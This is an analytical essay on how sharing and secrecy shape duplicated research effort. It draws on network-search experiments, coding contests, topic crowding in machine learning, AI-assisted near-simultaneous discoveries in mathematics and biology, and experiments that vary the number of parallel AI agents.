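Sharing a good result saves colleagues from searching for it but also gives them a reason to stop looking elsewhere. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated this trade-off with agents searching for the highest point of a rugged landscape, in which each location is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. Each agent copies a neighbour in its communication network if that neighbour has a better solution, and otherwise tries small changes to its own. When every agent can see every other, the group agrees quickly, but often on a minor peak from which every small step leads down. Good solutions spread more slowly when agents see only a few neighbours,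 so agents climb different hills and the group ends up with a better solution.

Mason and Watts (2012) tested the idea with people and found the opposite. Their participants searched a two-dimensional map for the best place to drill for oil and could see the results of their neighbours in one of eight networks. Groups did better in the networks that spread information faster. (The same eight networks have since served for AI agents, in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026).)

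One likely reason for the disagreement is that Mason and Watts's players could drill anywhere, so someone who had copied a good location could still try a distant one on the next turn. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran an experiment that stayed closer to Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. They had 180 data scientists build statistical models, mostly in groups of ten. In one task, participants predicted a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include, which allows 16,384 combinations. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove a variable or copy someone else's whole model, and the software undid any change that made the model worse. Participants in half of the groups saw the group's four best models, while those in the other half saw only the models of four fixed neighbours.

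The groups with limited communication found the better solution in all eight pairs of competitions. Their best model was on average 20% better, and in four pairs they found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. The fully connected groups had led at first, with average quality 69% higher after the first round, because 64% of their members immediately copied the best model available. But the extra communication made their search more repetitive. People in both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns trying something new, yet those with limited communication found 36% more distinct solutions.

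In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic found that whether well-connected or sparse networks of simulated agents perform better depends on how the agents learn from each other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members adopt the solution that most others propose, while sparse networks do better when members copy the most successful member. Following the majority probably helps because it keeps the whole group from adopting a single early success at once.

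Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, propose another explanation. In their simulation, 16 agents have different skills, so each can see some improvements that the others can't. Agents either copy a neighbour's solution or ask their neighbours how to improve their own. When agents only copied, sparse networks did best, and on hard problems the group's best solution was worse than if nobody had communicated. When agents only asked for advice, dense networks did best, and the group did better than the same agents working separately. Its average member did worse, however, because nobody could copy the best agent's solution.

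This simulation shows how both findings could be right. It doesn't establish that the same mechanism explains why they differ, because Mason and Watts's players saw each other's results but didn't advise each other.

### Sharing code during a contest or after it

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested disclosure on a harder problem and over a longer period. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder for a two-week contest to write a program that annotates genetic sequences quickly and accurately, a task from Harvard Medical School. They randomly divided the entrants into three groups with similar skill ratings. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In another, everyone could see each submission immediately. Members of the third group kept their code secret for a week and then shared everything.

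| | Disclosure at the end | Disclosure from the second week | Disclosure throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing programs during Boudreau and Lakhani's contest reduced effort. Active participants reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 hours when programs were disclosed at the end. Fewer people also took part, so the total hours worked were about half as high. Part of the reason may be that anyone could build on a good program as soon as its author submitted it, although the researchers reserved half of the sharing group's prize money for people whose code the winners had used.

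Participants who shared code also tried fewer approaches and concentrated on those that had already scored well. Yet their best program was much better than the best one written in secret. Thirty of the 33 active participants read other people's code, about 34 programs each, and their scores rose together as they built on the leading solutions. The group that kept its code secret spent much of its extra effort on approaches that had no chance of winning.

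Each form of disclosure was tested with only one group, so a single gifted participant could have accounted for much of the difference in best scores. It is somewhat reassuring that the group that began sharing in the second week had a best score between those of the other two. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early disclosure generally gives better results. They expect it to work best when people already know roughly which approach is right, and late disclosure to work best when a wide range of experiments is valuable.

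### When sharing saves work and when it narrows the search

Early sharing narrowed the search in both Brackbill and Centola's competitions and the TopCoder contest, but it made the best result worse only in Brackbill and Centola's. The most likely explanation is that the TopCoder programmers had more freedom to adapt what they saw. They could take one technique from a rival's code, combine it with another and rewrite the rest. Brackbill and Centola's data scientists could only adopt a whole model and then change one variable at a time, so those who copied the leader got stuck on the same solution.

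TopCoder's participants could also see programs that had scored badly, whereas the fully connected data scientists saw only the four best models. People can learn from a list of the best models which approaches look promising, but not which alternatives someone has already ruled out. Neither experiment tested the two kinds of information separately, so the benefit of sharing failures alone is unknown.

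A group may get both variety and reuse if its members wait before copying each other. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, well-connected groups performed well when members first asked each other for advice and copied only later. The TopCoder group that started sharing after a week tried almost as many approaches as the secretive group and had the highest median score, though it did not produce the best program.

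Most of these experiments compare ways of communicating at a fixed group size, so they show how sharing affects output but not how it affects λ. Sharing plans should raise λ when it prevents accidental overlap, because in the random-choice model overlap takes up a growing share of effort as more researchers join. Copying the leader could lower λ, because when everyone adopts the same solution, the number of other starting points given up grows with the group, from nine among ten people to 999 among a thousand.

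## Crowding of topics in machine learning research

Researchers across a whole field can crowd around its leading ideas, much as Brackbill and Centola's data scientists crowded around the leading model. The main evidence is publication records, which show what researchers write about and whom they cite. The records also go back far enough to compare the same field when it was small and when it was large.

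### Large fields and their most-cited papers

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. AI is among the ten largest of these subjects. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of only 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, but 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

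Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers and reviewers who can't keep up with new papers judge them by their relation to famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of those famous papers. New ideas may also arrive too quickly for any of them to gather attention. They compare this to a sandpile. If grains fall one at a time, a grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, they cause many small slides that interfere with each other.

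They also scored papers with a disruption index of the kind Huang and Xie criticise. Multiplying their percentages by the size of the field gives the number of disruptive papers.

| Papers in the field that year | Disruptive (score above 0) | Highly disruptive (top 5% of scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 papers | 8.8%, or 88 papers |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 papers | 3.6%, or 360 papers |
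| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 papers | 0.6%, or 600 papers |

If the number of highly disruptive papers measured progress and the total number of papers measured effort, λ would be 0.42 over the whole range. It would fall from 0.61 over the first tenfold increase to 0.22 over the second, which fits the prediction that λ falls as a field gets crowded. With the looser definition of disruption, λ would be 0.71.

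These exponents are rough. Papers are a poor measure of effort, since the number of papers per researcher can change. If papers in large fields have longer reference lists, part of the measured decline in disruption is an artifact of the index. Causation could also be reversed. Chu and Evans acknowledge in a supplement to their paper that researchers in small new fields may try many directions until they find a fruitful one, which then attracts the citations and the growth.

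### Topic diversity in AI research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at topics instead of citations. They started from 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used an algorithm to sort the abstracts into several hundred topics. They then used three measures of diversity, one based on how evenly papers spread over the topics, one on how much the topics differ, and one on both.

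By the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (neural networks with many layers) became widespread. It then stagnated from 2017, although 60% of all the AI papers date from after 2018. So the field stopped broadening, but there is less evidence that it narrowed. Crowding can increase even when diversity is constant, because if the number of papers doubles and every topic keeps its share, every topic has twice as many papers.

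Companies seem to have contributed to the crowding. In samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, those with at least one author employed by a company were less diverse on every measure. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how many papers each published, but the difference between companies and other organisations was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five of 18 versions of this analysis. The narrowest organisations included universities such as MIT and Stanford, as well as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

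Diversity within organisations was, if anything, rising. A field can stop broadening even while its members broaden, if they all add the same topics. Suppose three laboratories each work on a different topic, and all then take up language models. The number of topics at each laboratory rises from one to two, but the number in the field rises only from three to four.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers in a collection of 2.5 million from 2015 to 2025. Papers across computer science became more alike almost every year, starting long before ChatGPT, while those in mathematics and physics hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. The trend is compatible with stable diversity within AI, because AI made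 up a growing share of computer science.

Such measures can be misleading. Biomedical papers also seemed to be converging, but much of the similarity came from standard text about licensing and authors' contributions. The trend became much flatter once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases. In computer science, the share of papers that follow a common five-section order rose from 25% to 55%, so formatting may explain some of that field's convergence too.

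### The surge at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022. The number reached 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers.

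But the conferences grew so fast that the number of papers without such a keyword also nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Some older topics did shrink. At ACL, a conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019, and the five largest topics made up a growing share of the programme.

The results depend heavily on how researchers define a topic. When Khanbayov and Kurban counted only the label "large language models", they found about 1,300 papers in 2025 instead of 3,720. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with that in 2019–2021. Graph learning and offline reinforcement learning (training a system on recorded decisions instead of by trial and error) are among the five topics with the steepest declines. Khanbayov and Kurban, however, found that work on graph neural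 networks grew steadily and that papers on offline reinforcement learning reached 1.6 times their 2022 level. The two studies cover different papers and years, but the disagreement suggests that even the direction of a trend can depend on how researchers sort the papers.

### AI tools and the focus of other sciences

AI may also affect how scientists in other fields divide their effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, excluding computer science and mathematics. They used one language model to identify the papers that used AI methods and another to represent every paper as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together.

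Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Yet samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. How much scientists used AI on a topic depended on how much data was available, and hardly at all on the topic's funding priority.

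The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues also say that they can't fully establish cause and effect. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) studied a larger set of 227 million works and also found that research using AI is concentrated in fewer topics. They counted papers that used AI as a method separately from those that only mentioned it.

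The effect may change as AI improves. Most of the methods in Hao and colleagues' data predate chatbots, and Bekkerman and colleagues found no general narrowing of science after chatbots arrived. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. Only more capable AI leads them to more novel projects. Current AI agents may not be that capable yet. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) found that the agents' ideas are more concentrated than human papers in the same area.

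### Why researchers choose the same topics

Machine learning researchers have unusually strong reasons to work on the same things. One is that they share benchmarks, which are common tests with public rankings of results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had the money and authority to make shared tests the norm. A benchmark makes progress easy to see, but it favours methods that improve predictably on that test.

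*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks helped deep learning displace support vector machines and several other methods around 2014. Deep learning systems reliably score higher with more data and computing power, while the other methods benefit less. If researchers need a record score to publish in a prestigious venue, improving a proven method is safer than trying a new one. *Position* (2026) points out that the scores can be fragile, because a different test set may put a different method first.

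Hardware has a similar effect. Klinger and colleagues describe Sara Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery, in which an approach succeeds partly because it suits the available machines. Researchers had many of the key ideas of deep learning by the 1980s but couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the necessary calculations. Deep learning's success then attracted money for more chips, software and data, which made it even harder for other methods to compete.

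Career incentives also push researchers toward the same topics. The sociologist James Evans says in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* that scientific institutions reward people for extending existing knowledge step by step. In AI, large companies recruit many researchers from leading universities, so students who want those jobs have good reason to learn the companies' methods.

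Evans argues in *A crowded frontier* that the rapid circulation of results leads scientists to imagine the same combinations of ideas. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that researchers choose topics that are less than three years old, have recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year and have appeared at several conferences. In a test on past data, 27% of the topics that met similar criteria later at least tripled, compared with 13.5% of all topics. The rule may help one researcher, but it could add to crowding if many followed it, because they would all choose from the same short list.

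### The cost of cautious choices

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, compared scientists' choices of experiments with more efficient ones. They used millions of biomedical papers and patents spanning 30 years to build a network of chemicals, in which each link is a published relationship between two of them. They treated a chemical as important if it had many links, and an experiment as difficult if it connected distant parts of the network. They inferred the strategy scientists typically followed, then simulated thousands of alternatives on part of the network.

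Rzhetsky and colleagues found that scientists mostly studied important chemicals and their neighbours in the network of known chemical relationships. This was efficient while the network was new but not once it had matured. Ten famous chemicals form only 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500, so scientists who stay with the famous ones soon run out of new pairs to test. The study also found that taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would substantially speed up discovery.

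According to the website Science 2.0, a companion paper found that scientists were six times as likely to do repeat research as to create a new link between chemicals, so only about one study in seven created a new link. If every study had done so, new links would have appeared seven times as fast. This caution probably slows discovery by much less than that, because new links are harder to find and some repeats correct mistakes.

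This loss is also mostly separate from λ. The six-to-one ratio stayed stable for 25 years while the literature grew enormously, and a constant share of repeats slows progress without lowering λ. If scientists become more cautious because their field is mature, regardless of how many scientists there are, the loss counts toward β.

### When crowding is productive

Researchers who crowd into a good direction can build on each other's results. Suppose there are ten equally good methods, and ten teams each find a different 5% improvement to the same one. If the improvements multiply, that method becomes 63% better. If each team had instead improved a separate method by 5%, the best available method would be only 5% better. The gain would also be 5% if all ten teams had found the same improvement to the same method, and nine of them would have added nothing. Counting papers by topic can't distinguish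 the most productive of these cases from the most wasteful, since both produce ten papers on one topic.

The history of deep learning suggests that both concentration and diversity of research topics are useful. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) says the field's shift to deep learning began with AlexNet, a neural network that achieved a breakthrough error rate in 2012 on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, which carried a stigma at the time. A shared benchmark therefore helped researchers move together to a better method, but that method was available only because a minority had kept working on it while it was unpopular.

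Separating waste from productive concentration requires knowing whether the papers on a topic contain different results and whether later researchers use them. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same AI work cite each other less often, which suggests that these researchers build on each other less. This evidence is ambiguous, because papers written at the same time usually can't cite each other even when their results differ, and a fast-growing topic has many such papers.

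A popular topic can also create enough new projects to keep its extra researchers from overlapping, as in the random-choice model. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, grew out of work on language models. The conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied had one paper on it in 2023 and 97 in 2025.

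## Techniques and results found twice in AI

Publication records leave out whatever researchers keep to themselves, and the leading AI developers now withhold much of how they train their models. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size, the sources of its training data and the computing power used to train it. In March 2023, it withheld all of this from its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the index's questions also changed.

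Secrecy between firms causes accidental overlap of the kind that each firm can prevent among its own staff. Suppose there are 100 equally good projects and one laboratory with 50 researchers, each working on a different project. If the laboratory hires another 50, they take the remaining projects and output doubles. If the new 50 instead start a second laboratory, equally well organised but unable to see the first one's plans, about 25 of their projects will duplicate the first laboratory's. The two laboratories then cover about 75 projects between them, and λ for the doubling is just under 0.6 instead of 1.

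### Rebuilding o1

The best-documented case of a secret technique that others rebuilt is the reasoning model, a language model that learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) and that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time spent reasoning. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from users and did not describe the training method.

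The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a model similar to OpenAI's o1 ten weeks after the preview of o1. On 20 January 2025 it published DeepSeek-R1, including the weights and a paper explaining the method. On the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented Kimi k1.5. R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition for American school students and Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. Two companies had matched o1 on this test about four months after its preview appeared.

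OpenAI and DeepSeek could both build on earlier published work. In 2022, Google researchers showed that language models answer better when they write out their steps, and another group trained a model on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI published work in May 2023 on rewarding each correct step. DeepSeek described the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it may have been heading for the same result anyway. The release of o1 at least showed everyone that the approach worked on a large scale.

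OpenAI didn't disclose which method had worked for o1. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible reasoning steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to score each step. DeepSeek reports trying both ideas without success. It succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers, and Moonshot also did without the more complicated methods. If OpenAI had already tried and rejected those methods, DeepSeek's failed attempts were repeated work that a short note from OpenAI could have prevented.

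The rebuilding seems to have required little computing. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that turning its existing language model into R1 took 147,000 hours of GPU time, or $294,000. The existing model had taken about 2.8 million hours, so the step that repeated OpenAI's idea took about 5% of the total. Though people seldom mention it, most of the rest was also duplication, because each large developer trains its own general model on much the same public text.

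These figures leave out failed experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments took nine times as much computing as its final runs. At that ratio, the reinforcement learning would have cost about $3 million. OpenAI has not published what o1 cost, so we can't tell how much cheaper the second and third versions were than the first.

### What leaks out

DeepSeek may have drawn on more than published papers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. DeepSeek replied in the *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, though the web pages in its training data included AI-written text. Outsiders can't settle the dispute. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, so distillation could have passed on o1's answers much more easily than its way of reaching them.

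Once a developer publishes a model with its reasoning visible, others need to repeat very little of the work. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 47.0% on the same mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained that model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce, the training cost less and the model scored 72.6%.

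Staff who change companies can also carry knowledge, including knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish. These moves probably matter more between neighbouring companies in California, where employers can't enforce most non-compete agreements, than they did for DeepSeek's R1. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers could be traced had studied and worked only in China.

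Reinvention also happens inside a single company. In November 2022, researchers at Google described speculative decoding, which generates text two to three times as fast by having a small model draft several words and a large one check them all at once. Two months later DeepMind, which like Google belonged to Alphabet, published nearly the same method and reported that its researchers had worked on it independently. Google researchers had published a forerunner in 2018 that both groups could have started from.

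Researchers sometimes duplicate work because a lab has kept its data secret. OpenAI published the method behind CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, in January 2021, but not the 400 million captioned images it had trained on. By August a volunteer group called LAION had collected 400 million of its own. A small version of CLIP trained on them recognised 62.9% of the images in a standard test, compared with 63.2% for OpenAI's. The volunteers had repeated months of OpenAI's work to get almost the same result, but everyone else could then use their collection.

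### One talk, one model, two proofs

Companies and academics publish mathematical results quickly to secure priority. In July 2026, two groups submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. Hall describes how this happened in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*.

The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. An eavesdropper who intercepts a message can't split it into two versions that both become readable once the key is known. Earlier methods were inefficient or depended on unproven assumptions. Both new papers gave an efficient method that doesn't need such assumptions. One was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai of the University of California. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the open question at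 the same research institute in Berkeley that month. Both papers credited the central ideas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

The groups used the model differently. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, with four agents in parallel by default, and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA to help models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had tried the problem himself a couple of years earlier and failed, so the new model probably made a proof possible for both groups at once. Ananth told Hall that when someone now mentions an open problem, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". If many researchers do that after every talk, each new model will lead to many identical projects at the same time.

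### A rumour and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, spent about a year on related problems, with help from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They built on years of published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August 2026, they proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth external force.

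OpenAI started much later. According to its statement, quoted at length in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and then set an internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000. They proved blowup for Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Buckmaster and Alpöge hastily published their results on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its result the next day in its own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

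The dispute is about what OpenAI's model had learned from the other team. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It adds that the proofs differ significantly and that its result for the Euler equations is different because it has no external force.

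Even if no data leaked, the two efforts were not independent, because OpenAI began its own after hearing a rumour of the other. Sharing news of research normally reduces duplication, but this rumour caused it, because OpenAI learned that a result was within reach without learning what the result was. Willison compares the case with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

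A rumour can have this effect because it can raise the expected value of an attempt above its cost. Willison puts the cost of the tokens OpenAI used on all the problems at $15 million, at the public rate for a comparable model, so the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. Suppose a company values a famous proof at $50 million and thinks its agents have a 5% chance of finding it. An attempt is then worth $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't try. If a rumour raises the chance to 30%, an attempt is worth $15 million, or $7.5 million if the company expects to share the credit equally, and both exceed the cost. A human team that heard such a rumour would usually be too late because it would need months to catch up, but agents that can finish in four days make it worthwhile to start even when somebody else is close to a proof.

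### The enzyme system

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Claude analysed large numbers of DNA sequences and found that certain reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, sit beside repeated DNA sequences like those of the bacterial defence system CRISPR.

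A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied these enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it for research. Both groups had noticed the repeats and some of the same associated molecules. Mestre has no evidence that Anthropic used his team's material and can't tell whether the material influenced the discovery. Anthropic says it knew of no earlier description of the biology, that Claude does not learn from users' conversations, and that Claude's contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belong to a larger system.

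Both groups could search the same kinds of DNA data, so the overlap could have arisen without a leak. 张 reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, thinks existing human knowledge is enough for agents to keep reaching results before the scientists working on them. In 1922, Ogburn and Thomas held a similar view about inventions. But only a record of what Claude had learned and how people had directed the search could establish where this particular result came from.

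### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November the two companies themselves solved the same problem. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, some added and some subtracted, and computers can calculate it quickly. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no fast method can calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication. If so, two classes of problems, VP and VNP, are different. Many experts saw this as a step towards resolving the more famous question of P versus NP.

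Anthropic published a proof on 23 November 2026, American time, and OpenAI published its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later. Both came with Lean proofs, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December. Anthropic proved that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table must grow at least as fast as exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound is weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, but its paper also covers methods that only approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy.

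Accounts differ on how similar the proofs are. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes them as following different routes. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), giving his first impression in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the techniques look similar. Both proofs compress the problem and then finish with diagonalisation, a classic method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the best-known human programme for attacking the problem. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof first splits the problem into two cases and needs diagonalisation for only one.

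The two systems may have found the same route because few routes work, or because they drew on the same sources. Claude's paper cites more than a hundred works, including a manuscript by OpenAI. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI had made public by 7 October, lists an earlier, weaker lower bound comparing permanents with determinants. Anthropic's system could have built on that bound, in which case OpenAI's earlier publication would be one cause of the near tie.

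OpenAI says it had its result by 6 November, but 新智元 notes that OpenAI gave no evidence for this, and neither company disclosed how long its system had run. If OpenAI is right, it held a finished proof for 17 days and published it four hours after its rival's. The gap would then show how quickly OpenAI responded to a competitor, but would be little evidence of when either system found its proof.

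### Common causes and uncounted cases

| Result | What the two sides had in common | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unclonable encryption | The same model and the same talk | How much of the overlap came from the model |
| Blowup in fluids | Earlier literature, a rumour, and OpenAI's models | Whether one team's data helped to train the other's model |
| CRISPR-like enzymes | DNA data, and Claude | Whether unpublished material influenced the search |
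| VP ≠ VNP | Literature and a famous problem | When OpenAI had its proof |

None of these pairs resembles two researchers picking the same project at random. The unclonable encryption pair comes closest to a natural experiment on copies of one model, since the groups worked separately and used different methods of supervision, but both got the question from the same talk. The VP ≠ VNP pair is the best evidence that different companies' models can reach the same result, though the shared literature and the fame of the problem would make any two strong teams likely to converge. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model predicts this kind of crowding onto the most valuable problems, whether the researchers are people or AI agents.

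Near ties are also a poor guide to how much work the companies repeat. The catalogue of OpenAI's results lists 103 groups of related results in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and neighbouring fields. Suppose Anthropic had also obtained all of them, and each company had reached each one on a random day of the same year. The chance that both companies would reach a given one within 24 hours of each other is about 0.5%, so even complete duplication would produce only about half a near tie on average. Several near ties in a few months are more likely to reflect rumours, new models and companies hurrying to publish when a rival does.

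Like Merton's list of multiple discoveries, news reports seldom mention projects that failed or were abandoned when a rival announced the result. In September, OpenAI's agents produced more than half of their 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and another company's agents may have produced as many on the same problems. Aaronson mentions that both companies recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Other prominent results have no known duplicate, such as a new algorithm he describes for connecting the points of a network at the lowest cost, which three academics found with OpenAI's model.

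A second proof is also less useful as a check than a second result in structural biology. Once a computer has verified every step of a proof, another proof adds little confidence, although a separate formal version can help confirm that the computer checked the right statement. For the enzyme discovery, evidence from an independent laboratory could still show whether the pattern is real and what the system does.

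Fear of being scooped may now lead scientists to share less. 张 reports that Sandra Laurentino, a biologist at the University of Münster, uses AI only to check her code for errors, and first replaces variable names that could reveal her experiments. Samuel Mehr of the University of Auckland forbids students in his laboratory to upload protected information to commercial models. These precautions protect a laboratory's priority, but if scientists also start withholding plans and early results they used to discuss openly, more people and agents will repeat work without knowing it.

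## Experiments that vary the number of parallel AI agents

Researchers can measure how output depends on the number of AI agents by giving the same task to one, ten or a hundred copies of a model for the same number of hours and comparing the results. Near ties between companies can't show this, because nobody varied the number of agents while holding everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, with more than 8,000 agent runs.

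The experiment used 12 tasks in which a program can score attempts. In one, agents had to make a calculation run faster on an AI chip. In another, they had to fill gaps in a long mathematical proof written in Lean, and in a third they had to use readings from wells to work out where and when pollution had entered groundwater. The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours for every task except one, which allowed six.

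Wang and colleagues organised the agents in three ways. In the first, the agents worked alone, and only the best result counted. In the second, they formed a single large team with a forum where they could post findings and read each other's. In the third, they formed separate teams of ten, each with its own forum, and only the best team's result counted.

### A hundred agents, organised three ways

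| Task (higher is better) | 10 independent | 50 independent | 100 independent | 1 team of ten | 5 teams of ten | 10 teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled in a Lean proof (%) | 12.2 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| Speed of an attention kernel | 11.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| Source of groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 87.9 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 98.2 | 109.0 |
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 95.1 |
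| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Speed of a text-generation kernel | 1.77 | 2.12 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.04 | 2.16 |

Adding more independent agents soon brought little further improvement. Depending on the task, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did, and 20 achieved 60% to 94%.

Teams of ten scored 10% higher on average than independent agents when each approach used ten agents in total, and 27% higher when each used 100. With 100 agents, teams scored higher on ten of the 12 tasks. They scored nearly three times as high as independent agents on the Lean proof, and without that task their average advantage with 100 agents is about 12%.

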